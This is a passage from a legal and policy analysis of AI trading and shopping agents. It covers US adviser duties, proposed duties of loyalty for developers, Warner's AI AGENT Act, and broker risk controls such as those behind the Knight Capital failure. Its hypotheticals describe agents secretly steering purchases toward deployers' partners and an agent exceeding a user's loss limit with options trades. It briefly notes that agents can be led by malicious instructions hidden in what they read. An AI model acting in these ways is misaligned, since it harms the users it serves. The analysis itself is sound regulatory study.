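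FINRA's 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December, goes further. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), its suggested safeguards include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. But the whole purpose of Robinhood's agents is to place trades. FINRA seems to have had firms' internal agents in mind, and the safeguards are suggestions rather than rules. Still, a broker may find it awkward to keep its own agents out of the order system while selling customers an agent with direct access to it.

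FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* (2025) warns the public about a similar product, auto-trading, in which an outside service sends orders straight to a customer's broker, which carries them out at once. Registered advisers may offer auto-trading, and must put the client's interests first when they do. FINRA cautions that unregistered services may not meet that standard, and that a customer could lose heavily before realising any trades had taken place.

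An outside assistant connected through MCP closely fits the definition. The warning has no legal force, and FINRA aimed it mainly at services that promise easy profits, which Claude and ChatGPT do not do. But it shows that FINRA sees a third party with this kind of access as doing an adviser's work.

At least one court has been receptive to that view. In *SEC v. Terry's Tips* (2006), an options newsletter publisher that also ran an auto-trading programme for subscribers argued that it was not an adviser, but a federal court in Vermont refused to dismiss the case.

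### The $10,000 under each arrangement

When the user runs the software alone, existing duties offer almost no protection, and this is reasonably settled. The person who published the free model received no payment from the user and gave the user no advice, and the broker recommended none of the four orders.

With a general assistant connected by MCP, the company behind the assistant is the most plausible adviser. It receives a subscription fee, and its product chose the options for one customer. Whether the company is in the business of giving investment advice remains unsettled. Robinhood probably didn't recommend the options, since it chose neither them nor the assistant. But Regulation Best Interest also covers advice about which type of account to open, so although a general advertisement would not count as a recommendation, a message urging this particular customer to open an agentic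 account might.

The case is strongest for a broker's own in-app agent. If the user approves each trade, the agent is proposing a specific purchase to a specific customer, which is a clear recommendation. If approvals are off, the agent has enough discretion that the broker could lose its exception from the Advisers Act. In both cases, it is unsettled whether the agent's choices count as the broker's.

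Robinhood's employee testing agreement attributes the agent's output to the model alone. But it also describes the company that runs the model, which was Anthropic during the test, as a data processor under contract to Robinhood. Under that contract, the company may use customers' data only to provide the agent service to Robinhood. That makes the company look like a supplier, and FINRA has long told brokers that they stay responsible for supervising work they outsource. A broker that bought stock picks from a research company and sent them to customers as its own could not blame the research company for a bad recommendation.

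Some existing rules would still need adjustment. FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts requires the customer to authorise a named individual in writing and a supervisor to approve each discretionary order promptly. Software is not an individual, and no supervisor could promptly approve every order from an agent that trades every minute.

Proving a duty also would not automatically get the user's $4,000 back. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Advisers Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover their fees, but not their investment losses. The SEC said that Regulation Best Interest gives customers no new right to sue. The user would normally have to bring an arbitration claim for negligence or breach of a duty under state law, using the federal rules as evidence of how the firm should have behaved.

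### The thirteen questions from Congress

The letter that Foster, Sherman and other House Democrats sent to the SEC on 23 June contains thirteen questions and covers most of these gaps (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026).

The members asked whether, before the products launched, the SEC had consulted the brokers and AI companies involved or given any of them approval, exemptions, no-action relief or guidance. They also asked what guardrails it requires or recommends, including whether these cover limits on funding, positions and order size; trade approvals; transaction logs; a process for customer disputes; or restrictions on the customer data that models can access.

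Other questions concern duties directly. The members asked whether a customer's choice to use a third-party agent reduces any of the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest. Besides registration and best interest, they asked whether agents, or the people who control them, must disclose conflicts, keep records or accept fiduciary duties. They also asked what liability developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, and whether the SEC has analysed particular models' ability to comply with securities law.

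The remaining questions cover developers' use of customers' financial information, the danger that similar models will all trade the same way, and the possibility that agents will act on invented facts, rumours or malicious instructions hidden in what they read. The members closed by asking whether the SEC has enough authority or needs new legislation.

They asked for written answers by 31 July. The SEC does not appear to have published any, though it may have replied privately. The question about a broker's obligations is perhaps the most important, because the SEC could answer it without deciding whether an AI company is an adviser.

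SEC examiners may be the first to address whether existing duties cover these agents. The agency's examination priorities for the next twelve months, announced in October, include new reviews of brokers under Regulation Best Interest (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*).

### Coinbase's registered adviser

One company has accepted adviser duties for a product built on a language model. Coinbase, the US cryptocurrency exchange, announced Coinbase Advisor on 16 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Expands App With AI Investment Adviser and Developer Platform*. Customers describe their goals in a chat and receive a personalised strategy that can include crypto, shares and derivatives. A subsidiary, Coinbase Advisors, LLC, provides the service and is registered with the SEC as an investment adviser.

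Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), the short summary that advisers must give retail clients, states that the firm must act in the client's best interest and not put its own interest first. The firm charges no advisory fee but may share in the revenue its affiliates earn from clients' trades, which it discloses as a conflict. A company can therefore take on adviser status without charging for advice, which weakens any argument that an agent must fall outside the Act because it charges no fee.

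The service is also much more limited than an agent with an open-ended mandate. It has no discretion, and Coinbase says every action requires the customer's approval. The firm does not monitor clients' accounts, but it promises to review the model's output periodically to check that recommendations stay consistent with the programme's stated objectives. Coinbase also warns that the output may be inaccurate or incomplete, although that warning could not release a registered adviser from its duty of care.

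In the $10,000 example, Coinbase Advisor would have had to propose the options to the user, who could have refused. If the user had accepted, the firm would have needed a defensible reason to think the options suited someone who wanted steady growth.

Coinbase shows that a company can combine a language model with adviser duties, at least when a person approves each trade. But Coinbase also accepts outside agents, so a customer who reviews every trade can have a registered adviser, while one who gives an outside agent full discretion may have none. People who favour applying existing duties think this is backwards, because the second customer depends far more on the software's judgment.

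### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British brokers owe retail customers a duty even when they have not recommended anything. Since 2023 the Consumer Duty, a rule of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for these customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. A UK broker that offered the agent in the example would have to consider whether large losses on options were foreseeable for customers who wanted steady growth, even if it called the account self-directed.

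The duty leaves customers responsible for their own choices and does not guarantee them against losses. Customers cannot sue a firm simply for breaching it, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to customers and can order a firm to pay compensation.

The Mills Review of AI in financial services, published in July 2026, stressed that the Consumer Duty remains important as firms adopt AI, and identified possible benefits for vulnerable customers as well as risks. Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, concludes that firms must consider whether supporting agents will produce good outcomes, which makes the decision more complicated than it is for US firms. He also asks whether a broker implies approval of a particular agent by supporting a connection to it.

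The FCA has not yet written rules for consumer agents. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has suggested that the regulator would have to adapt its framework, and has called for clear accountability and the right level of human oversight. A paper on agents that make payments, co-written by the FCA's head of innovation, discusses a "know your agent" framework. A firm using it would establish whom an agent acts for, what it may do, how the user documented that authority, what records exist of its actions and who is liable.

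Under EU law, a firm that manages a customer's portfolio needs a licence to do so and owes the customer a duty of suitability. The law defines portfolio management as managing investments for individual clients, with discretion, under mandates the clients have given. In 2012 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, applied this definition to services that automatically execute trading signals in customers' accounts. ESMA regards such a service as portfolio management if the customer does not have to act before each trade. In 2023 guidance to national regulators, ESMA took a similar view of copy trading, in which an account automatically repeats another investor's trades.

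This undermines one of the US brokers' main arguments, that the customer's instruction proves the customer made the investment decision. Under the EU definition, a mandate is a normal part of portfolio management, because professional managers also work within goals and limits that their clients set. An in-app agent that bought the options with approvals off would fit the definition well. If the user had to approve each trade, the firm would more likely be giving investment advice, which also carries a duty of suitability.

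ESMA was considering human traders and signal providers, so its view applies to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy is weaker for an outside assistant, because the broker supplies only a connection and the assistant's maker may have no financial licence. A broker that only executed orders would still have to ask whether the customer had the knowledge and experience to understand options. It would have to warn a customer who did not, but could then let the purchase go ahead.

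### Assistants that were never meant to give investment advice

The natural objection from companies that make general assistants is that they built a product to write emails, debug code and answer questions about almost anything, not to give investment advice. Nobody calls a spreadsheet maker an adviser just because customers use the software to plan their portfolios.

The Advisers Act applies to companies that give advice about securities as a business, whatever they set out to do. The SEC staff's 1987 reading covers firms whose main business is something else, and the Act's text supports that reading. The Act has an express exception for lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose investment advice is solely incidental to their profession, but none for software companies. Congress would hardly have needed the exception if having another main occupation were enough to avoid the Act.

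The spreadsheet comparison also fails when the agent has discretion. A spreadsheet calculates what the user tells it to, and the user decides what to buy. In the example, the user never mentioned options.

The objection is more persuasive for a developer that only licenses its model to other companies. The developer may not know that a customer has built a trading product, and it has no relationship with the people who use that product. The company that runs an assistant is more likely to know, because the assistant gains a tool for placing orders when a user connects a brokerage account. The company could then limit the assistant to specific instructions, require approval for each trade, or pass open-ended requests to a registered adviser.

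If every conversation about savings made a company an adviser under the Act, assistants might refuse to discuss money, and people who cannot afford professional advice would lose a useful source of information. A narrower approach would apply adviser duties only when an assistant chooses securities for a particular person and can buy them in that person's account. FINRA's definition of auto-trading is close to this, but it does not distinguish an agent that chooses investments from one that only carries out a precise order. The SEC could make that distinction in guidance under the existing Act, much as it explained in 2019 how much discretion a broker may exercise before becoming an adviser.

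## The case for a new duty of loyalty on developers and deployers

A user tells an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, and pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the second seller. The user stays within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the agentic loyalty problem. A human legal agent who did the same would breach the duty of loyalty, but it is unclear whether anyone owes that duty when software makes the purchase.

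People who want a new statute see this kind of hidden steering as the main danger of consumer agents, and think neither contract nor securities law deals with it. The most detailed proposal is *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), an August policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It argues that the developer and the deployer should both owe users a duty of loyalty when an agent acts with delegated authority, starting with fields such as finance and health care.

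### How a company can steer an agent

A deployer can steer an agent without changing the model by writing a system prompt. Deployers routinely add these instructions, which the model receives with the user's request and the user normally doesn't see. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked companies' instructions above users' in its February 2025 version. A shop needs that ranking so that customers can't talk its chatbot into giving discounts. But a deployer could also use it to make a shopping agent favour certain sellers. A developer can produce the same bias in training, which may leave no written instruction to find.

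Contract law is little help because the companies write the terms. Regulation Best Interest lets brokers handle many conflicts of interest by disclosing them, and it does not apply to the $450 purchase.

General consumer law comes closer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for companies to disclose commercial ties that might affect a recommendation's credibility. However, the AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues cite concern companies that exaggerated what their products could do. An agent can do everything its maker advertises and still favour the maker's partners. The researchers think the FTC could challenge such favouritism as unfair, but consider it unclear whether the agency will.

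Their main example is Amazon, whose "Buy for Me" agent, launched in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. Amazon has since folded it into Alexa for Shopping. The company has reasons to keep shoppers in the app, collect data on purchases from competitors and promote its advertisers, and it does not tell users how the agent weighs these interests against the users' own. Amazon therefore has an incentive to steer shoppers, but only experiments can show whether agents act on such incentives.

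### Why agency law does not supply the duty

A new statute may be needed because the common law duty of loyalty, which binds people who act for others, does not fit software. For the duty to arise, one person, the principal, must agree that another will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other must consent. Software cannot consent, and the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. Even if a court held that software owed the duty, the software would have no money to pay damages.

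The company behind the software does have money, but Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would treat the company as the user's legal agent, because the user does not control it. Control doesn't require close supervision. A client who could never write a legal brief still controls a lawyer, because the client can give instructions and the lawyer must follow them or withdraw. A consumer can instruct an AI agent in a similar way, but cannot tell OpenAI how to train a model or Robinhood what to put in a system prompt, and neither company has agreed to take such instructions.

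*Acting with AI* (2026) instead concludes from this lack of control that when a user gives an agent only a goal and the agent chooses a harmful or high-risk method, liability should fall on the developer or deployer that gave it the freedom to do so. An employer who controls how an employee works is liable for the employee's wrongs, but someone who hires an independent contractor for a result generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. The user resembles the contractor's client. This argument assigns liability for harm but does not require the company to avoid conflicts of interest.

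Other scholars would change agency law itself. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to recognise computer programs as legal agents and hold the people and companies behind them strictly liable. Another proposal would give agents limited legal personhood, so that they could make contracts and bear responsibility themselves. Legal personhood would not help the user who lost $4,000 unless the law also required someone to give the agent money to pay claims. The Stanford proposal avoids this problem by putting the duty on companies and using agency law only as a template.

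The philosopher Benjamin Lange argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that existing fiduciary principles may already extend to these companies. Lange distinguishes relationships that are fiduciary by category, such as trusteeship, from those that become fiduciary because of how the parties deal with each other. Developers have discretion over matters central to users' welfare, users cannot check how developers use it, and users come to rely on them over time. Those facts alone are not enough, since an employer also has discretion over an employee's interests but is not a fiduciary. Lange thinks the relationship becomes fiduciary because the developer has undertaken to act for the user by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user. Such an undertaking can bind a company even if its contract disclaims it.

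On this theory, the company would owe duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Where several companies are involved, each would owe the duties that match what it controls. For example, the company that sets the training goals would have to avoid goals that favour itself, and the company that monitors and updates the system would have to do so with care.

The theory fits an assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details better than it fits an agent used for a single purchase. It is also mainly a philosophical account of what developers owe, and a company whose terms deny any advisory role would contest it in court. A statute would make developers' duties clearer to users and companies.

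### The four obligations in the Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues would require developers and deployers to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, including referral fees and revenue sharing. If an agent booked a hotel that paid its deployer a commission, the deployer would have to tell the user. But they do not think disclosure is enough, because users may never see the options the agent rejected and may have no better agent to switch to.

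The second obligation therefore prohibits companies from steering users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests. A deployer could still let its agent book a partner's hotel if the hotel was a good choice, but it would breach the duty if the agent did so without mentioning cheaper hotels with better reviews.

The duty would also bar companies from using the data they collect through an agent for anything except carrying out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent. They would need that consent to sell the data or use it for advertising or model training. Similarly, lawyers breach their duty of loyalty if they trade shares on a client's confidential information, even if the client loses nothing.

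Finally, the brief would require companies to get the user's affirmative consent before an agent takes certain high-stakes actions or acts in sensitive fields, including financial services. Read literally, this could require users to approve every trade and end the Robinhood setting that lets agents trade without approval. But the brief also rejects a blanket approval requirement, because it would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Congress would have to decide whether a user who approves a mandate has also approved the trades made under it.

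To keep the duty narrow, the brief borrows a drafting technique from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which protects workplace pension and benefit plans. Under ERISA, a company is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions, such as exercising discretion over a plan's assets or giving investment advice for a fee. The Supreme Court explained in *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000) that the same company can therefore be a fiduciary when making one decision but not another.

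Under a similar statute, Robinhood would owe a duty of loyalty when its in-app agent picked the options, but not when the company set the price of using a model. OpenAI would not owe the duty to someone who only asked ChatGPT what an option is. Limiting the duty in this way partly addresses the worry that broad duties would stop assistants from discussing money at all.

ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from a US law firm, shows an advantage and a weakness of this approach. ERISA can make a service provider a fiduciary even if it has no one-to-one relationship with the people whose pensions are at stake, so a similar law could bind a developer that has no contract with the user. But developers make the choices that bias an agent long before any user delegates a task, so a developer might argue that it was not exercising delegated authority when it trained the model.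 The law would have to cover those earlier choices expressly, at least when they affect how an agent carries out a user's task.

The brief does not rely on private lawsuits to enforce the duty. Few people would discover that an agent had overpaid by $25, and fewer would sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report agents' unauthorised actions and financial damage to the FTC. They propose giving agents digital credentials that identify the user, the company in control and what the user has authorised. Today an agent often presents the user's own credentials, so a merchant cannot tell the agent from the user.

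### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June. Much of it concerns competition. It would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms, and require the platforms to admit these agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In return, agents and the companies that provide them would have to meet certain duties.

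Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let them register by declaring their own compliance, but it or an approved certification body would have to evaluate each registration within 180 days. A user who operates an agent personally also counts as a provider and would have to register.

The loyalty clause forbids an agent from managing a user's affairs, including financial accounts, in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". The draft uses "custodial user agent" to mean an agent that a user has authorised to deal with a large platform. The wording is odd because software cannot benefit from a commission, and the clause mentions neither the provider nor a seller that pays the commission. The FTC would probably read the clause to include the provider. If it did not, it could rely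 on the next clauses, which prohibit actions that cause reasonably foreseeable harm or conflict with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. For example, a person who asks for the best price does not expect the agent to pay $450 when the same item costs $425.

The draft also requires agents to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, and to keep real-time records that the user can request. Agents could not use the user's data for advertising or any other secondary commercial purpose. Users could not waive these duties by contract or any form of consent. The draft is therefore stricter on data than the Stanford proposal, which would allow other uses with informed consent. It is also stricter than the Investment Advisers Act, which lets clients consent to disclosed conflicts of interest.

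This is the bill that press coverage, such as Nair (2026) in *The Fiduciary Frame*, describes as having "non-waivable fiduciary-style duties" of care and loyalty. The draft never uses the word "fiduciary", but Warner's office calls the duties "fiduciary-like legal obligations" in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026). Nair also reports a ban on secretly favouring suppliers because of kickbacks. The draft has no separate clause on kickbacks, but its general duties would probably prohibit them.

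The FTC would enforce the Act as it enforces its rules on unfair and deceptive practices, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. It could also remove a provider from the register. Providers would have to take reasonable measures to keep their agents compliant, and a "pattern or practice" of violations by an agent would count against its provider, though a single bad trade might not. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue.

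Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the FTC is independent enough for this role now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. She worries most about registration, because a politicised agency would decide which companies could offer agents on the largest platforms.

The Act might not protect Robinhood's customers. It covers agents that deal with platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Personal finance is one of the covered industries, but Robinhood has well under 50 million customers. An agent that traded only through Robinhood would therefore probably fall outside the Act, though the same agent would be covered when it shopped on Amazon.

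Warner introduced the bill as the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's record lists no other sponsor and shows a referral to the Commerce Committee. *Designing Loyalty* still called the bill a discussion draft a month later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the introduced version contains the same non-waivable duties but doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent makes an error or exceeds its authority.

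### Training agents to be loyal

Riedl and Desai think companies could do much of this before any law requires it. Developers generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The agent that paid $450 could meet all three goals, since it completed the task, could have done so without lying and caused no apparent harm. Riedl and Desai would add loyalty to these goals, so that agents seek the full benefit of a transaction for the user within the law.

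They also identify a form of disloyalty that involves no commission. Suppose an agent buys the more expensive of two identical record players because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training favours. The developer has spent the user's money on its own values, however admirable they are. An investor could make the same complaint about an agent that avoided oil companies without being asked.

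Companies have an incentive to adopt good practice voluntarily because it can help them in court. eBay spent almost $20 million a year on detecting counterfeits, and Riedl and Desai credit that system with helping it defeat a lawsuit by the jeweller Tiffany. But Tiffany wanted counterfeits off the site and had the means to look for them. Individual users are much less able to detect disloyalty, so companies have less reason to fear being caught.

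Regulators would also struggle to detect favouritism because, as Goodman notes, a plausible but mistaken guess about what a user wants can look the same. An agent might book a partner's hotel because of a commission or because it wrongly inferred that the user cared about the gym. The records that the AI AGENT Act requires would show the booking, but current models cannot reliably explain why they made it. An investigator would learn more from the system prompt, the training goals and tests that compare the agent's choices with and without a commission.

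### The dispute over information fiduciaries

The proposal revives an argument about social media and search companies. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) is the best-known criticism. Lina Khan later chaired the FTC, which would enforce Warner's bill.

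Khan and Pozen first object that directors already owe duties to shareholders. If a company makes its money by exploiting users, its directors cannot be loyal to both groups. Robinhood faces a version of this problem because its shareholders gain when customers trade more, while a loyal agent would often tell customers to trade less.

They also feared the idea would encourage "an enervating complacency" about the power of large platforms. A company could accept a vague duty of loyalty, keep the business model that caused the problem and point to the duty whenever someone proposed stricter regulation.

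Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that corporate law lets directors pursue profit only if the company meets its legal obligations, including those to users. A statutory duty of loyalty would therefore limit what directors could do for shareholders. Asset managers already owe fiduciary duties to clients while having shareholders of their own. Tuch accepts, however, that the proposal needs to define the scope and strength of the duties more precisely.

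Others have replied by treating the idea as a guide to legislation. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, on the blog TeachPrivacy, objects that Khan and Pozen took it "far too literally". Harold Feld, writing for the LPE Project, values it as a framework for privacy laws. The Stanford proposal follows this approach by translating loyalty into specific obligations.

Tuch's reply deals with the legal conflict better than the financial one. Directors who must obey a duty of loyalty still have reason to interpret it narrowly, and asset managers face detailed rules and regular examinations that most AI companies do not. But the duty should be easier to apply to consumer agents than to social media, because the user gives the agent a defined task and the deployer can charge a subscription instead of selling influence over the user's choices.

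The risk of a vague duty remains. Warner's office says providers could earn money from affiliate links as long as the agent did not put its own interests ahead of the user's. A company that receives commissions from hundreds of hotels could defend almost any single booking as reasonable. Under the draft Act, a certified provider would also be presumed to have complied with its duties. Regulators could rebut that presumption, but certification could still give a company the sort of cover that Khan and Pozen feared.

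A ban on particular payments would be easier to enforce than a duty of loyalty, because an investigator can more easily find a commission in a company's accounts than determine why a model made a particular choice. ZwillGen suggests that lawmakers could forbid developers from using compensation structures that put their revenue in conflict with users' outcomes. Some useful free services might then have to start charging.

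### When the user wants a reckless trade

Suppose the user had instead told the agent to put all $10,000 into options that expire on Friday. The trade is legal, and the user understands that they could lose all of it. A loyal agent clearly should not let the broker's earnings from options lead it to encourage the trade, but whether the agent should refuse is less clear.

Under ordinary agency law, a human agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions and pass on important information. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) takes a similar view of conversational assistants. Erickson wants them to act like trusted advisers who respect the user's autonomy and refuse only egregious requests. For instance, an assistant could help someone gamble but suggest a helpline if the person showed clear signs of a problem. Erickson would consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether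 it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects other people.

On that approach, the agent should explain that the user could lose the whole $10,000 by Friday, disclose that the broker profits from the trade, and then place the order if the user still wants it. It should be more cautious if the user says the money is for rent or has spent the night trying to win back losses. Refusing every risky trade would also be disloyal if the deployer's real aim was to protect itself from bad publicity.

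The AI AGENT Act could lead to a different result on the platforms it covers. It prohibits actions that cause any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, and no form of consent can waive that prohibition. Losing money on short-dated options is foreseeable, so the clause, read literally, would require the agent to refuse the trade even if the user understood and accepted the risk. It could also rule out many ordinary investments, since any share can fall. Congress could avoid this by specifying that market losses from risks the user knowingly took do not count as harm.

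### The $10,000 under a duty of loyalty

In the original example, the agent misread its instructions, but nobody had paid it to favour options. According to ZwillGen, the duty of care is about doing the work well, and the duty of loyalty is about doing it for the right reasons. Erickson also accepts that fiduciaries make honest mistakes. A duty of loyalty alone would therefore leave the user with the $4,000 loss.

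Of the four obligations in the Stanford proposal, only the consent requirement might have changed the outcome, by giving the user a chance to spot the mistake. The companies had no relevant commercial tie to disclose, no partner to favour and no need to misuse the user's data.

Warner's bill would do more in principle, because it includes a duty of care and requires agents to follow directions. The four options trades look careless and, on the natural reading, broke the user's limit on losses. But even if the bill covered Robinhood, the FTC would be more likely to act on repeated failures than on one customer's loss, and the user would have no new right to sue for the $4,000.

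If Robinhood's system prompt had told the agent to prefer options because they brought in more revenue, the same four trades would be a breach of loyalty. In traditional fiduciary law, a court can order a disloyal fiduciary to give up its profit even if the client lost nothing, and a statute could extend that remedy to deployers. The user would first have to find out about the instruction, so supporters of this position also want access to records and a regulator that can investigate.

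If the user had run a free model on their own, there would be no separate deployer to owe the duty, and Lange leaves open whether the model's developer would owe anything. With a general assistant connected through MCP, the company that offered the assistant would owe the duty, and existing securities law may not cover that company. For the in-app agent, Robinhood would owe the duty, and the model's developer could share responsibility for any bias that came from training.

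## The case for risk controls at the broker, and the trading failures behind it

A regulator who enforces a duty of loyalty has to work out why an agent chose a trade. Supporters of risk controls want the broker to stop a dangerous order first and look for the reason afterwards. Every order passes through the broker's systems, so a limit there works whether the agent misread its instructions, followed a biased system prompt or crashed halfway through a task. It also works when a user runs a free model at home, a case that adviser duties and a duty of loyalty barely cover.

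Trading firms have followed similar rules for years. The best-known evidence for them is a loss that one broker's software caused in 45 minutes.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the firm's trading failure in detail.

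Knight's automatic router split each customer's order, called the parent, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a programme for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on an old function named Power Peg.

Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was filled.

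Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. The router turned 212 small retail orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

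After about 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other investors were also affected, as the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight did over half of the trading in them.

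Knight had controls, but each had a gap. A cap on order prices did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

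The SEC fined Knight $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC also criticised Knight's response to an earlier accident, in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others had the same weakness.

An automatic check of the shares going out against the shares ordered would have helped Knight. Duties of loyalty or suitability would not have, because nobody there had a bad motive or made a bad investment decision. Knight is an imperfect parallel for consumer agents, since one agent with $10,000 cannot build up a position worth billions. A closer parallel would be a fault in the broker's own connection to its customers' agents. For example, if the order tool failed to confirm trades, thousands of agents might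 send the same orders again.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, US share prices had plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC traced the fall to one large sale, made when investors were already nervous. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion, according to extracts from the official report that TraderPlanet published.

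WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how the company's algorithm sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished within 20 minutes. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly traded them among themselves. That raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The fall spread to individual shares, and over 20,000 trades were made at prices more than 60% above or below those of moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

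People still disagree about the cause. Press reports identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day (CNNMoney, 2010). In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly saw an ill-timed trade by someone who used a "fire-and-forget algorithm", not a systemic problem. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' home in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but several economists doubt that his orders had much effect.

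Regulators could choose a remedy without settling the question. The crash in E-mini futures ended after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Within weeks the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers that paused trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% in five minutes. Price bands later replaced them. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, which the crash had not reached. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% and again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

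### The Market Access Rule

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which Knight later broke. It applies to brokers with access to an exchange or a similar trading venue, and it covers orders from customers who direct their own trading. A broker must comply even when someone else's software wrote the order.

The broker must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance. It must also check orders, both one at a time and over a short period, and block those that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. Other controls must keep orders within the securities laws. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these systems, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them.

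The SEC let each broker set its own limits. A broker protecting its own capital has little reason to set a tight limit for a customer who pays in cash, because the broker loses nothing if the customer's investments fall to zero.

The rule may also apply too late in the chain to protect individuals. Many retail brokers pass their orders to a wholesale firm that has the exchange connection. Knight was such a firm, and its 212 orders came from other brokers. A wholesaler sets limits for the broker that sends the orders, so one customer's $1,000 purchase would be unlikely to trigger them.

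### European rules for algorithmic traders

The European Union regulates algorithmic trading under MiFID II, its main law on investment services. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, EU regulators reviewed firms' controls and found uneven practice. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how national regulators should apply the existing rules.

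ESMA interprets algorithmic trading broadly, to include any trading where software decides whether to place an order or sets its timing, price or quantity, even if a person must approve the order before it goes out. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count. A consumer agent that fills in an order would therefore be trading algorithmically even if the user had to approve it.

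Firms that trade this way must test their algorithms before using them and again after any material change, such as retraining a machine-learning component. Their systems must cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The firms also need a kill function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading as it happens.

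Before an order reaches the market, it has to pass five controls:

- a price collar, which rejects prices too far from the market;
- a maximum value for each order;
- a maximum number of shares or contracts for each order;
- a cap on the number of messages sent to the exchange;
- a throttle that stops a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times.

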